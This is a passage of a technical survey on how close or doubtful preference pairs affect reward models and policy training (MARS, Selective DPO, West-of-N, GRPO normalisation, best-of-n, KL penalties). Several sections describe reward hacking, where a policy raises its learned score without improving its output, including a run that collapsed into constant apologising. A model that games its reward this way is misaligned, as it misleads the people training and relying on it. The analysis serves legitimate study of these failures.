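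Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on 1,000 pairs from each of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared MARS to training without augmentation, to uniform augmentation, which gives every pair the same number of paraphrases, and to an older method called West-of-N. MARS had the highest pairwise accuracy on all three datasets. It also had the highest ratio of mean margin to standard deviation, but this adds little to the accuracy result, because the ratio determines pairwise accuracy if margins are normally distributed.

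They then used the reward models to train two policies of about a billion parameters with a PPO-style method and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct judged the policies' responses. The table gives the win rate of the policy trained with MARS.

| Policy | Dataset | Against West-of-N | Against uniform augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | HH-RLHF | 52% | 51% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54% | 58% |
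| TinyLlama 1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | HH-RLHF | 62% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | UltraFeedback | 54% | 52% |

Only the comparison between MARS and uniform augmentation tests whether close pairs deserve more attention, because both methods paraphrase. Five of the six win rates are between 51% and 53%. Even with 500 judged prompts, each would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the published rates have no margin of error. All six favour MARS, but the two policies for each dataset appear to share a reward model, so there are only three separate tests of the training data. If the two methods were equally good, all three tests would favour MARS by chance one time in eight. A 3-billion-parameter judge is also poor at detecting small differences in quality.

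The settings may explain why the advantage is so small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a budget of 2,000 paraphrases per round and set τ to 0.1, which gives a pair with a margin of 4 67% as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of zero. If half of the 1,000 pairs had a margin of zero and the other half a margin of 4, the close pairs would get 2.4 paraphrases on average and the others 1.6. At τ = 1, the averages would be 3.9 and 0.07. The experiment therefore compared uniform augmentation with a slight preference for close pairs, and did not test a strong preference.

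A revised version of *MARS* (2026) adds the semantic distance between the two responses as a second criterion, to increase the contrast between them. This partly addresses the objection about near-identical responses. The revision also reports improvements on RewardBench and AlpacaEval. But semantic distance doesn't distinguish a difference in quality from a difference in topic or style, and it doesn't show whether the label is correct.

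### Dropping the difficult pairs

Larger measured effects support dropping close pairs, though they come from DPO, not reward-model training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse even when their labels are correct.

They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the policy's implicit margin stayed above 0.4. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained each ten times on different samples of data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

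To find the easiest pairs, Selective DPO splits the training set at random into halves, trains a DPO model on each half and uses it to calculate the loss on the other. It does this three times and averages each pair's three held-out losses. That average correlated at about 0.93 with the learning step, the point in training when a model learns the pair, and it takes less compute than tracking every step. Selective DPO then trains only on the pairs with the lowest average loss, usually the easiest half.

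Held-out loss is not the same thing as closeness. The table shows how three rules treat a pair at different margins.

| Margin | Weight in ordinary training | MARS paraphrases, relative to a margin of zero (τ = 0.1) | Loss used by Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 4.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Selective DPO discards the strongly negative pairs first, and discards close ones only if the cutoff is strict enough. MARS and Selective DPO therefore both give strongly negative pairs less emphasis than ordinary training does. They conflict only over pairs near zero, and an experiment that removes both strongly negative and close pairs at once can't show how much damage the close pairs did.

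Gao and colleagues found that including the difficult half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4 points across four models, with a reward model as the judge. They had tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the selected data, so the setup did not favour their method. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference compared with shuffling them, so the gain came from leaving the hard pairs out.

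The next table compares full training runs on two models. AlpacaEval 2 measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 48.8 |

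Gao and colleagues took the DPO results on AlpacaEval from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gain. They acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which fits the smaller improvement in length-controlled win rates.

A cutoff chosen by win rate on open-ended prompts can evidently remove most of what a model needs for a different task, such as mathematics. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's mathematics score dropped because mathematical pairs are often among the difficult ones, and because the policy often reached the right answer but ignored the required format. Training on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6.

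To test whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset known for its quality. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. However, if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave the same number wrong. The result is therefore evidence that most of the hard labels are correct, but a large minority could still be wrong.

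Their experiment with model size is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5 models on growing shares of the same dataset, starting with the easiest pairs, and estimated where performance peaked. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion one. If hard pairs were harmful only because of wrong labels, the best share would probably be about the same for both. A 7-billion model also did better with its own ranking of difficulty than with the 3-billion model's. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the model, and a pair that one developer should drop may be useful to another with a larger model.

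Selecting pairs by loss can also make a model overconfident, even when it ranks the responses correctly. Take 100 similar pairs with a true gap of 1, where 73 labels favour the better response and 27 the worse. A model with the correct scores gives the 73 a margin of 1 and the 27 a margin of −1, so selection by loss discards the 27 first. The remaining labels are unanimous, and further training on them keeps widening the margin. Selection by absolute margin would treat all 100 pairs alike and keep the disagreement. Gao and colleagues present the larger margins of Selective DPO on test pairs as an advantage, but this overconfidence may account for some of them.

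None of this directly gives a rule for dropping pairs with small reward-model margins. When Gao and colleagues compared difficulty with the margins of ArmoRM, an independent reward model, the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, and GPT-4's ratings separated the three groups no better.

### Which model finds the pair close

Part of the disagreement comes from using "margin" for two quantities. An explicit margin comes from a separate reward model, and an implicit one from the policy that DPO is training. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) that the two often give contradictory verdicts on the same data. They combine them into a measure called alignment potential:

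alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

Suppose a pair has an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 0.2. Its potential is the difference, 2.8, which is high because the reward model separates the two responses clearly and the policy has not yet learned to. A pair with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 has a potential of only 0.1, as does a pair with margins of 3 and 2.9, which the policy has already learned. This rule selects pairs that are close for the policy and drops those that are close for the reward model.

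The measure depends on the reward model being right and the two scales being comparable. Because it uses absolute values, it can miss pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the reward model favours the chosen response by 3 points and the policy favours the rejected one by 3, the potential is zero, although the policy has more to learn from that pair than from any other in the example. Ru, Huang and Zhang, in *RMO*, also attribute weak training signals in DPO to a poor distribution of margins, and propose reshaping it.

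### Pairs from the best and worst samples

Developers can also avoid close pairs when they create the data. *West-of-N* (2024) describes self-training in which a policy writes N responses to a prompt, and a reward model trained on existing preferences picks the best and the worst. Developers then add these two to the training data as the chosen and rejected responses of a new pair. If the reward model compares responses two at a time, a tournament determines the best and the worst.

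Pairing the best and worst of several responses widens the margin between their scores. If the scores of a policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 points on average, the best and worst of 8 by 2.8, and the best and worst of 16 by 3.5.

Wider score gaps protect against random noise in the reward model, but not against bias. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. It would rank about 15% of random pairs wrongly, but well under 1% of pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses. If the reward model also gives a bonus for length, and that bonus varies as much between responses as true quality does, half of the average score gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses comes from length. A reward model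 trained on these pairs would then learn to reward length as strongly as quality.

*West-of-N* reports that, on three datasets, self-training improved reward models about as much as additional human labels did, and more than two other ways of generating synthetic preferences. The simplest version of the curvature argument doesn't explain these gains well, because it assigns little value to pairs with wide margins. But curvature depends on the model's current scores. A new reward model that starts with all margins near zero has a curvature factor of about 0.25 on every pair, and the synthetic pairs can train it on responses that the human data didn't cover.

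West-of-N's weaker results in the MARS experiments may be due to the initial reward model. A small reward model trained on 1,000 pairs does not reliably identify the best and worst responses, and self-training repeats the model's systematic mistakes.

### When a new label is possible

Whether to keep a close pair depends first on why it is close. If informed annotators split because the responses are equally good, training on more copies of one person's choice doesn't help, and developers should record a tie or drop the pair. If informed annotators would agree and the model has missed the difference, the pair is worth keeping as long as the recorded label is probably right. Model size also matters, since a small model may fail to learn a subtle distinction and memorise the label instead. Developers can test this by training with and without the difficult pairs and comparing the results on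 trusted labels, preferably for each type of prompt, since an overall average can hide a loss in one area, such as mathematics.

Developers who can afford new judgements have an alternative to paraphrasing or discarding a doubtful label. Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples to label next. If 100 close pairs each have a true gap of 0.5, a single label is right 62% of the time.

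| Use of the 100 pairs | Share of pairs with the right label |
|---|---|
| Keep one label, or paraphrase it nine ways | 62% |
| Take the majority of five independent labels | 72% |
| Ask one annotator who is right 90% of the time | 90% |

The last row applies only when better information or expertise can settle which response is better. That is possible for a factual claim but not for a matter of taste. In the relabelling experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, annotators with search tools helped far more than annotators without them, which suggests that many pairs can be settled this way.

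A few votes can also show when to stop labeling a pair. Five annotators who choose at random will be unanimous only 6% of the time, compared with 59% if each independently has a 90% chance of picking the same response. A split among five labels is therefore a reason to record the vote shares and go on to another pair. A unanimous vote justifies collecting more pairs of the same kind.

Active learning should cover pairs with strongly negative margins, where the reward model strongly prefers the response the human rejected, as well as pairs with margins near zero. A careful second judgement on a strongly negative pair either corrects a wrong label or confirms that the model has made a confident error. The Skywork team concentrated new labels on pairs similar to those where their reward model had contradicted a human, while MARS and Selective DPO both de-emphasize strongly negative pairs.

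## How ranking errors reach the policy

A ranking error on a close pair can be almost harmless. If two responses are nearly equal in quality and the reward model puts the worse one first, a policy that follows the ranking still writes a nearly equal response. Regret measures the damage as the true reward lost by following the learned ranking instead of the correct one. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the average over prompts of

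true reward of the best response − true reward of the response that the reward model scores highest.

With two responses, regret is the true gap between them if they are ranked wrongly and zero otherwise, so expected regret is the gap times the probability of a ranking error. The table uses the earlier error formula with noise of s = 0.5 and no bias.

| True gap | Chance of a ranking error | Expected regret |
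|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.085 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.023 |
| 2 | under 0.01% | under 0.001 |

Ranking errors are most common in the closest pairs, but pairs with a moderate gap produce more expected regret. Expected regret is at most about 17% of s for any gap.

### Fewer close pairs, smaller regret

Luo and colleagues describe how common close pairs are with a margin condition. For every t between 0 and ½, it requires that

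share of prompts where the best response beats an alternative with probability at most ½ + t ≤ c × t^(α/(1 − α)).

Here c is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means that fewer prompts have another response nearly as good as the best one. Their bound on regret is a constant times (e²)^(1/(3 − 2α)), where e² is the average squared error of the reward model's scores. Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3.

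| α | Limit on close prompts when t halves | Regret bound when e² falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | Unchanged | Falls 4.6-fold |
| 0.5 | Halves | Falls 10-fold |
| 0.8 | Falls 16-fold | Falls 27-fold |
| Near 1 | Falls almost to zero | Falls almost 100-fold |

The argument splits prompts by whether their gap is below or above a threshold. Each error below the threshold does little harm. Above it, the model can choose wrongly only if its score errors add up to more than the gap, which is rare when e² is small. If few prompts have small gaps, the threshold can be set higher, which makes errors above it even rarer.

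The published comparison overstates what the margin condition contributes. Regret on a prompt can't exceed the combined error in the two scores the model put in the wrong order, so average regret is at most √2 × e even without the condition. That bound already has an exponent of one half, and the published bound improves on it only when α is above 0.5.

The bounds are also worst cases. Under Luo and colleagues' result for neural networks, halving the regret bound for a reward function with ten input dimensions and a smoothness of 2 on their scale would take about 2 million times as many comparisons when α is near 0, and 128 times as many when α is near 1. The result is useful mainly for its qualitative conclusion that a reward model can have sizeable score errors and still choose well when most prompts have a clear best response.

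This reassurance applies when a system picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt and the reward model's errors are small on average over the responses it chooses from. Policy training differs in that it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, updates the same parameters on every prompt, and changes which responses the policy writes.

### Small differences under a weak KL penalty

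As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy under a KL penalty scales starting probabilities in proportion to e^(r/β). For any two responses to a prompt, this means that

new odds = starting odds × e^(score difference / β).

Suppose the reward model scores the worse response 0.3 points higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of the worse response over the better one rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the starting policy wrote the two equally often, the optimal policy writes the worse one 95% of the time.

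| β | Shift in the odds for a score difference of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 400 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million to 1 |

Under Bradley–Terry, a reward difference of 0.3 means that about 57% of annotators would choose the higher-scored response, or odds of 1.3 to 1. Training a policy with β = 1 multiplies its odds of producing that response over the other by the same factor, and a small enough β turns the slight majority into near certainty. The MARS experiments used a coefficient of 0.02. Training usually stops before reaching the optimal policy, so actual shifts are smaller than those in the table.

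If the two responses are equally good, the policy loses variety but almost no quality. The harm is greater when the reward model has missed a large difference in quality. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the long wrong answer outscored the correct one by 0.18 points. That gap multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong answer by 6 at β = 0.1 and by about 8,000 at β = 0.02.

### Errors that point the same way

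The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel or add up. A bias too small to notice on any one pair can therefore dominate a long training run. Suppose the error on each prompt has a random part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a shared part of 0.05 that always favours longer answers. Over 100 prompts, the random parts typically add up to about 5 in either direction, and the shared parts add up to 5. Over 10,000 prompts, the random total is typically about 50 and the shared total is 500.

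Suppose the starting policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 words regardless of content. Length then changes the score difference between two typical answers by only about 0.05 points, but the optimal policy's average length rises by 0.001 × 50² / β words. That is 25 words at β = 0.1 and 125 words at β = 0.02. The padding may lower true reward only slightly on any single prompt, but the loss recurs on every prompt.

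A shared error can also make training fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising, which raised its score, until the training run collapsed.

### Near ties in GRPO

GRPO can make small score differences more important than they would be under the KL penalty alone. In its standard form, it calculates the advantage of each response in a group as

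advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores in a group by the same positive number does not change the advantages. The table shows two groups of four responses.

| Response | Scores in a close group | Scores in a spread-out group | Advantage in both |
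|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1 | −0.45 |
| B | 2.01 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 2.02 | 3 | 1.34 |
| D | 1.99 | 0 | −1.34 |

The differences in the close group are a hundredth of those in the other group and could easily be noise, but they affect the policy's training just as strongly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two responses, the division leaves only the sign of the score difference. A pair that differs by 0.001 then counts as much as one that differs by 5. But if all the scores in a group are exactly equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

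This problem hardly arises when an automatic checker marks each response right or wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation of the marks must lie between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by it can therefore favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of reward model scores has no such lower limit. If seven responses tie and the eighth scores higher by any amount, the eighth receives an advantage of 2.47, the same as one correct answer among seven wrong ones.

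*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect by treating each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it accounts for 20% of the variance in scores in a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 96% in a group where that standard deviation is 0.1. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation gives both groups a variance of 1, so the second group adds almost five times as much noise variance to the update as the first. Without division, the two groups add equal amounts of noise, and the first supplies nearly all the useful signal.

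Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Their policies were better without it when a Bradley–Terry model supplied the rewards, but it made little difference in mathematics, where a checker supplied them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for a prompt's normalised gradient that, for a given amount of reward noise, is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the large advantages that come from nearly identical scores "illusory advantage" and treats them as a cause of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its output.

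Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. It has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, which is 0.011 for the close group, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.0011. If the standard deviation stayed constant and training reached the optimum, a score difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scored response by more than 7,000, compared with 1.1 without division.

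PPO subtracts the prediction of a second network, called the critic, from each response's reward. Many implementations then divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than that of a group. If the batch standard deviation is about 1.1 and the critic predicts the group average correctly, the close group's advantages lie between −0.014 and 0.014. If the critic predicted 1.8 for this prompt, all four advantages would be about 0.2 points higher before scaling. On average this constant doesn't favour any response, but it makes individual updates noisier.

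Batch scaling slows the effect of a near tie but doesn't change the policy that training ends at. If the reward model prefers the wrong response by 0.3 points, many small PPO updates can still move the odds in its favour towards 20 to 1, the optimum under the penalised objective at β = 0.1. Batch scaling doesn't remove shared biases either, because they produce small advantages in the same direction in every batch.

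A newer alternative, *STAR-GRPO* (2026), keeps groups whose scores seem unreliable but reduces their influence by shrinking their advantages. It assesses each response in two ways and uses the pair of assessments to estimate reliability. This should catch scores that depend on how the response is presented to the reward model, but it can't catch an error that both assessments share.

### When the scores are too close together

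*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits dividing by the standard deviation with making training more stable. Without it, a reward model whose scores barely differ can leave the policy almost nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared score difference between two independently sampled responses. Ru and colleagues note that if the policy writes just two responses, equally often, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin between their scores. A margin of 2 gives a variance of 1, and a margin of 0.1 gives 0.0025.

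Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO change the probability of each sampled response in proportion to how far its score is from a baseline, usually an average. When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every change is small, and the objective is almost flat around the current policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

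(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the learned one. A reward model's accuracy does not affect the result, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

A more accurate reward model can therefore train a worse policy in a given amount of time. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every response. One reward model ranks all the pairs correctly but scores the likely responses almost equally, so the policy may improve arbitrarily slowly. The other scores one good response far above the rest and gets nearly every other pair wrong. With 1,000 possible responses, only 0.2% of the pairs include the good response, so the second model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. The policy still improves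 quickly if it already writes the good response reasonably often.

In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a reward model that kept the order of the true reward but compressed its differences was perfectly accurate, yet it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones did. This is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because with longer training the true reward under a less accurate model levels off sooner and may fall.

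If a reward model compresses all its scores equally, developers can compensate by multiplying them by a constant. This doesn't work when the model separates some kinds of response well and others badly. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can separate one policy's typical responses but give nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

Dividing by the group standard deviation removes the flatness, because every group with any score difference gets advantages of ordinary size. Whether this helps depends on why the scores are close. If the responses are equally good, a flat objective is correct, and division trains the policy on noise. If the reward model ranks the responses reliably but with margins that are too small, division recovers useful information. If the reward model gives close scores to responses that differ greatly in quality,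 its ranking may be wrong. The flat objective then barely changes the policy, while division may train the policy towards the worse response.

### The luckiest error in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so scores that are close together don't slow it down. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. But with an imperfect one, picking the highest-scoring response also favours responses whose scores are far too high.

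Suppose a tenth of a policy's responses are equally excellent and the rest are 2 points worse. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. A set of 100 samples contains about ten excellent responses, and the highest-scoring one has an average error of about 0.77 in its favour. With 1,000 samples, that average rises to 1.25. The top score keeps rising, but the quality of the selected response has stopped improving because the reward model is now choosing among equally good responses.

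This kind of luck is harmless by itself, since every likely winner is excellent. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 is poor but contains a phrase that lifts its score above all the excellent ones. The chance of drawing at least one such response is about 1% with 10 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

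The effect on the policy depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed among good and bad responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for a high score doesn't lower true quality if the errors are independent of quality and large errors are rare enough. The paper attributes the declines that other researchers have observed to errors that depend on quality.

In one of its examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model's scores have an error with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, and are exact for all others. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because about 97% of them have a quality between −1 and 1 and received large positive errors. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 3 therefore selects worse responses on average, even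 though the average error is zero at every level of quality.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also traces this kind of failure to errors among the highest-scoring responses, where a reward model has to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Overall pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model ranks these responses, since few ordinary test pairs contain two of that quality.

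### How much improvement the labels can support

More comparisons make it possible to choose better responses, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in average true reward over the starting policy:

gain ≤ S × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

S is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, and M is the number of comparisons. The number p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which stands in for how well labels from one prompt carry over to others.

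The limit has two parts because either the KL divergence or the amount of data can be the tighter constraint. A divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K random responses, and the best of that many normally distributed values is about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. Even with perfect knowledge of those responses, the policy can do no better than choose the best one. The table gives the limits in units of S for p = 0.01.

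| Comparisons | Limit with K = 2 | Limit with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

At K = 2, the policy stays so close to its starting point that more comparisons don't raise the limit on its possible gain. At K = 10, increasing the comparisons from 100,000 to 10 million raises that limit by only 15%. With 1,000 comparisons, a divergence beyond about 3 doesn't increase the possible gain but gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM).

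The same limit applies when annotators' choices are random and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proofs also show that a suitable set of comparisons and reward model can come within a constant factor of the limit, and with noisy labels that factor depends on the amount of noise. This agrees with the earlier finding that more data can make up for random label errors. In tests with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, gains grew roughly with the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model.

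The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one response carries no information about a similar one. Real reward models generalise between similar responses. The theory also leaves out shared annotator bias. Its formula limits only how much a policy can gain, and a biased reward model can lower true quality even at a divergence well below the recommended limit.

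### Responses that the labels don't cover

As the policy's responses become less like those that annotators compared, the reward model has to extrapolate, and a wide margin between two scores no longer indicates a reliable ranking.

Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model learned from their choices to add 0.2 points for each extra 100 words. If it applies this rule to a 1,000-word answer, it will score that answer 1.4 points above a 300-word one, other things being equal. That margin implies an 80% probability that annotators would prefer the longer answer, although most people might find it tiresome. A check that flags only small margins would miss this pair.

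A reward model's accuracy can differ greatly between other models' responses and the policy's own. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on existing UltraFeedback pairs and another only on pairs written by their starting policy, and labeled both sets using the same simulated true reward.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
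| Existing UltraFeedback pairs | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The policy's own pairs | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested both reward models on UltraFeedback would choose the first, although it is less accurate on the responses it would have to score during training. Even the second column describes only the starting policy. Lambert calls the later stage, when the reward model's score is still rising but human-judged quality has begun to fall, over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes generalisation to new prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

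Sparse labels can mislead training even without extrapolation. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two types of reward hacking that can arise when a response appears in few comparisons. In Type I, a poor response looks good by chance, and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and training makes a good starting policy worse.

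Rashidinejad and Tian's proofs use a prompt with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, annotators have compared the good response A many times, but the poor response C perhaps only once. If A's reward is one point higher than C's, Bradley–Terry gives C a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, DPO and several of its variants raise C relative to A because of that single label. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with a probability of at least 10%, the resulting policy can fall short of the best available one by more than 0.15. This holds for any dataset size, because C can be correspondingly rarer in larger datasets.

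A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it measures distance from the starting policy regardless of how many labels support the change. Suppose the starting policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and only A is good. One trained policy gives A 58% of the time, and B and C 21% each. Another gives C 58% of the time, and A and B 21% each. Both have the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so they receive the same penalty, although the first gives the good response almost three times as often.

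In the Type II case, the starting policy already favours the best response, but the dataset barely covers it, and the few labels that involve it may favour other responses. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that training can then lower the true reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses doesn't prevent this, because the best response may never appear among them.

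The two failures need opposite precautions. Lowering the estimated reward of every rarely compared response protects against a poor one that won by luck, but it also drives the policy away from a good one that the dataset omits. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a cautious reward estimate with labels that change during training, so that pairs with little support gradually stop affecting the policy. The cautious estimate favours responses that the data cover well, while the changing labels keep the policy closer to its starting point where the data are sparse. Developers must decide how much weight to give each, depending on whether they trust the starting policy or the preference data more.

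## What experiments show about the trained policy

Many experiments on doubtful pairs measure only the reward model's accuracy. Those that also train a policy are harder to interpret, because the optimiser, the prompts and the judge affect the result too. Most of them also change other things besides how close pairs are treated.

### PPO with corrected labels

In 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured preference strength in HH-RLHF, trained reward models that treated suspect labels in different ways, and then trained a policy with each reward model. The policy was a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards.

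| Reward model | Suspect labels | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unchanged | None |
| Margin | Unchanged | The pair's preference strength |
| Flip | Reversed | None |
| Flip and margin | Reversed | The pair's preference strength |
| Soft label and margin | Smoothed | The pair's preference strength |

PPO ran for 2,000 iterations without a KL penalty, so that the penalty would not mask differences between the reward models. Late in training, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose fast and erratically with the baseline and margin-only models, but it rose steadily with the three models that reversed or smoothed suspect labels. The perplexity of the policies' text, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, also fluctuated late in training with the first two models and stayed fairly stable with the other three.

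Some of this contrast may be due to the scale of the scores. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the reward models had different score ranges, and a model with larger score differences can change a policy more in the same number of steps.

Response quality also needs its own test, because steady divergence does not measure it. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' responses to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. On the harmful prompts, the policies from all four modified reward models clearly beat the baseline, including the margin-only policy, whose training had been unstable. The gains were smaller on the ordinary requests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts contained more noise, or that the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage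 points, so the test could easily miss a modest gain in helpfulness.

Such comparisons can be hard to judge. In one example, the question was whether it is legal in Florida to put nails into a bat. The starting model answered that making weapons for self-defence is generally legal, the baseline policy declined to give legal advice, and the soft-label policy answered that such a bat is generally not legal. A judge may prefer the last answer to the refusal because it engages with the question. But the two direct answers contradict each other, and choosing between them requires checking the law.

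The corrections in this experiment targeted labels that the reward models contradicted. Their only effect on near ties was to require a small margin. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran one test on close pairs, in which they trained a reward model on only the tenth of the training data that ranked between 30% and 40% in preference strength. Requiring a margin made this model slightly more accurate, while smoothing hardly changed its accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not train a policy with either version of the reward model.

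A second set of PPO runs used a reward model trained with SimCSE, which was intended to make it more sensitive to small differences. SimCSE passes the same text through a network twice with different random units switched off, then trains the network to pull the two resulting representations together and push those of different texts apart. Chosen and rejected responses then overlapped less in the reward model's internal representations, PPO became more stable, and the policy did slightly better in GPT-4's comparisons. The method may help with pairs whose difference the reward model had missed, but it adds no evidence about which response is better.

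### Labels for the strength of a preference

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator would mark their preference for a correct explanation of why dough rises over a false one as stronger than their preference between two almost equally friendly greetings. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this takes less precision than rating each response on a scale, where people may agree on the better response but use the numbers differently.

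Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the policy's implicit margin on the weaker preference as the required margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(margin of stronger preference − margin of weaker preference).

Suppose the stronger preference currently has a margin of 1.0 and the weaker one 0.8. The stronger preference then has a weight of 1 − σ(0.2), or 0.45, compared with 0.27 in ordinary DPO. Training treats the weaker margin as a fixed number, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by lowering that margin, even far enough to reverse the weaker preference. The method also limits the required margin to between 0 and 10 and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss was unstable without these measures.

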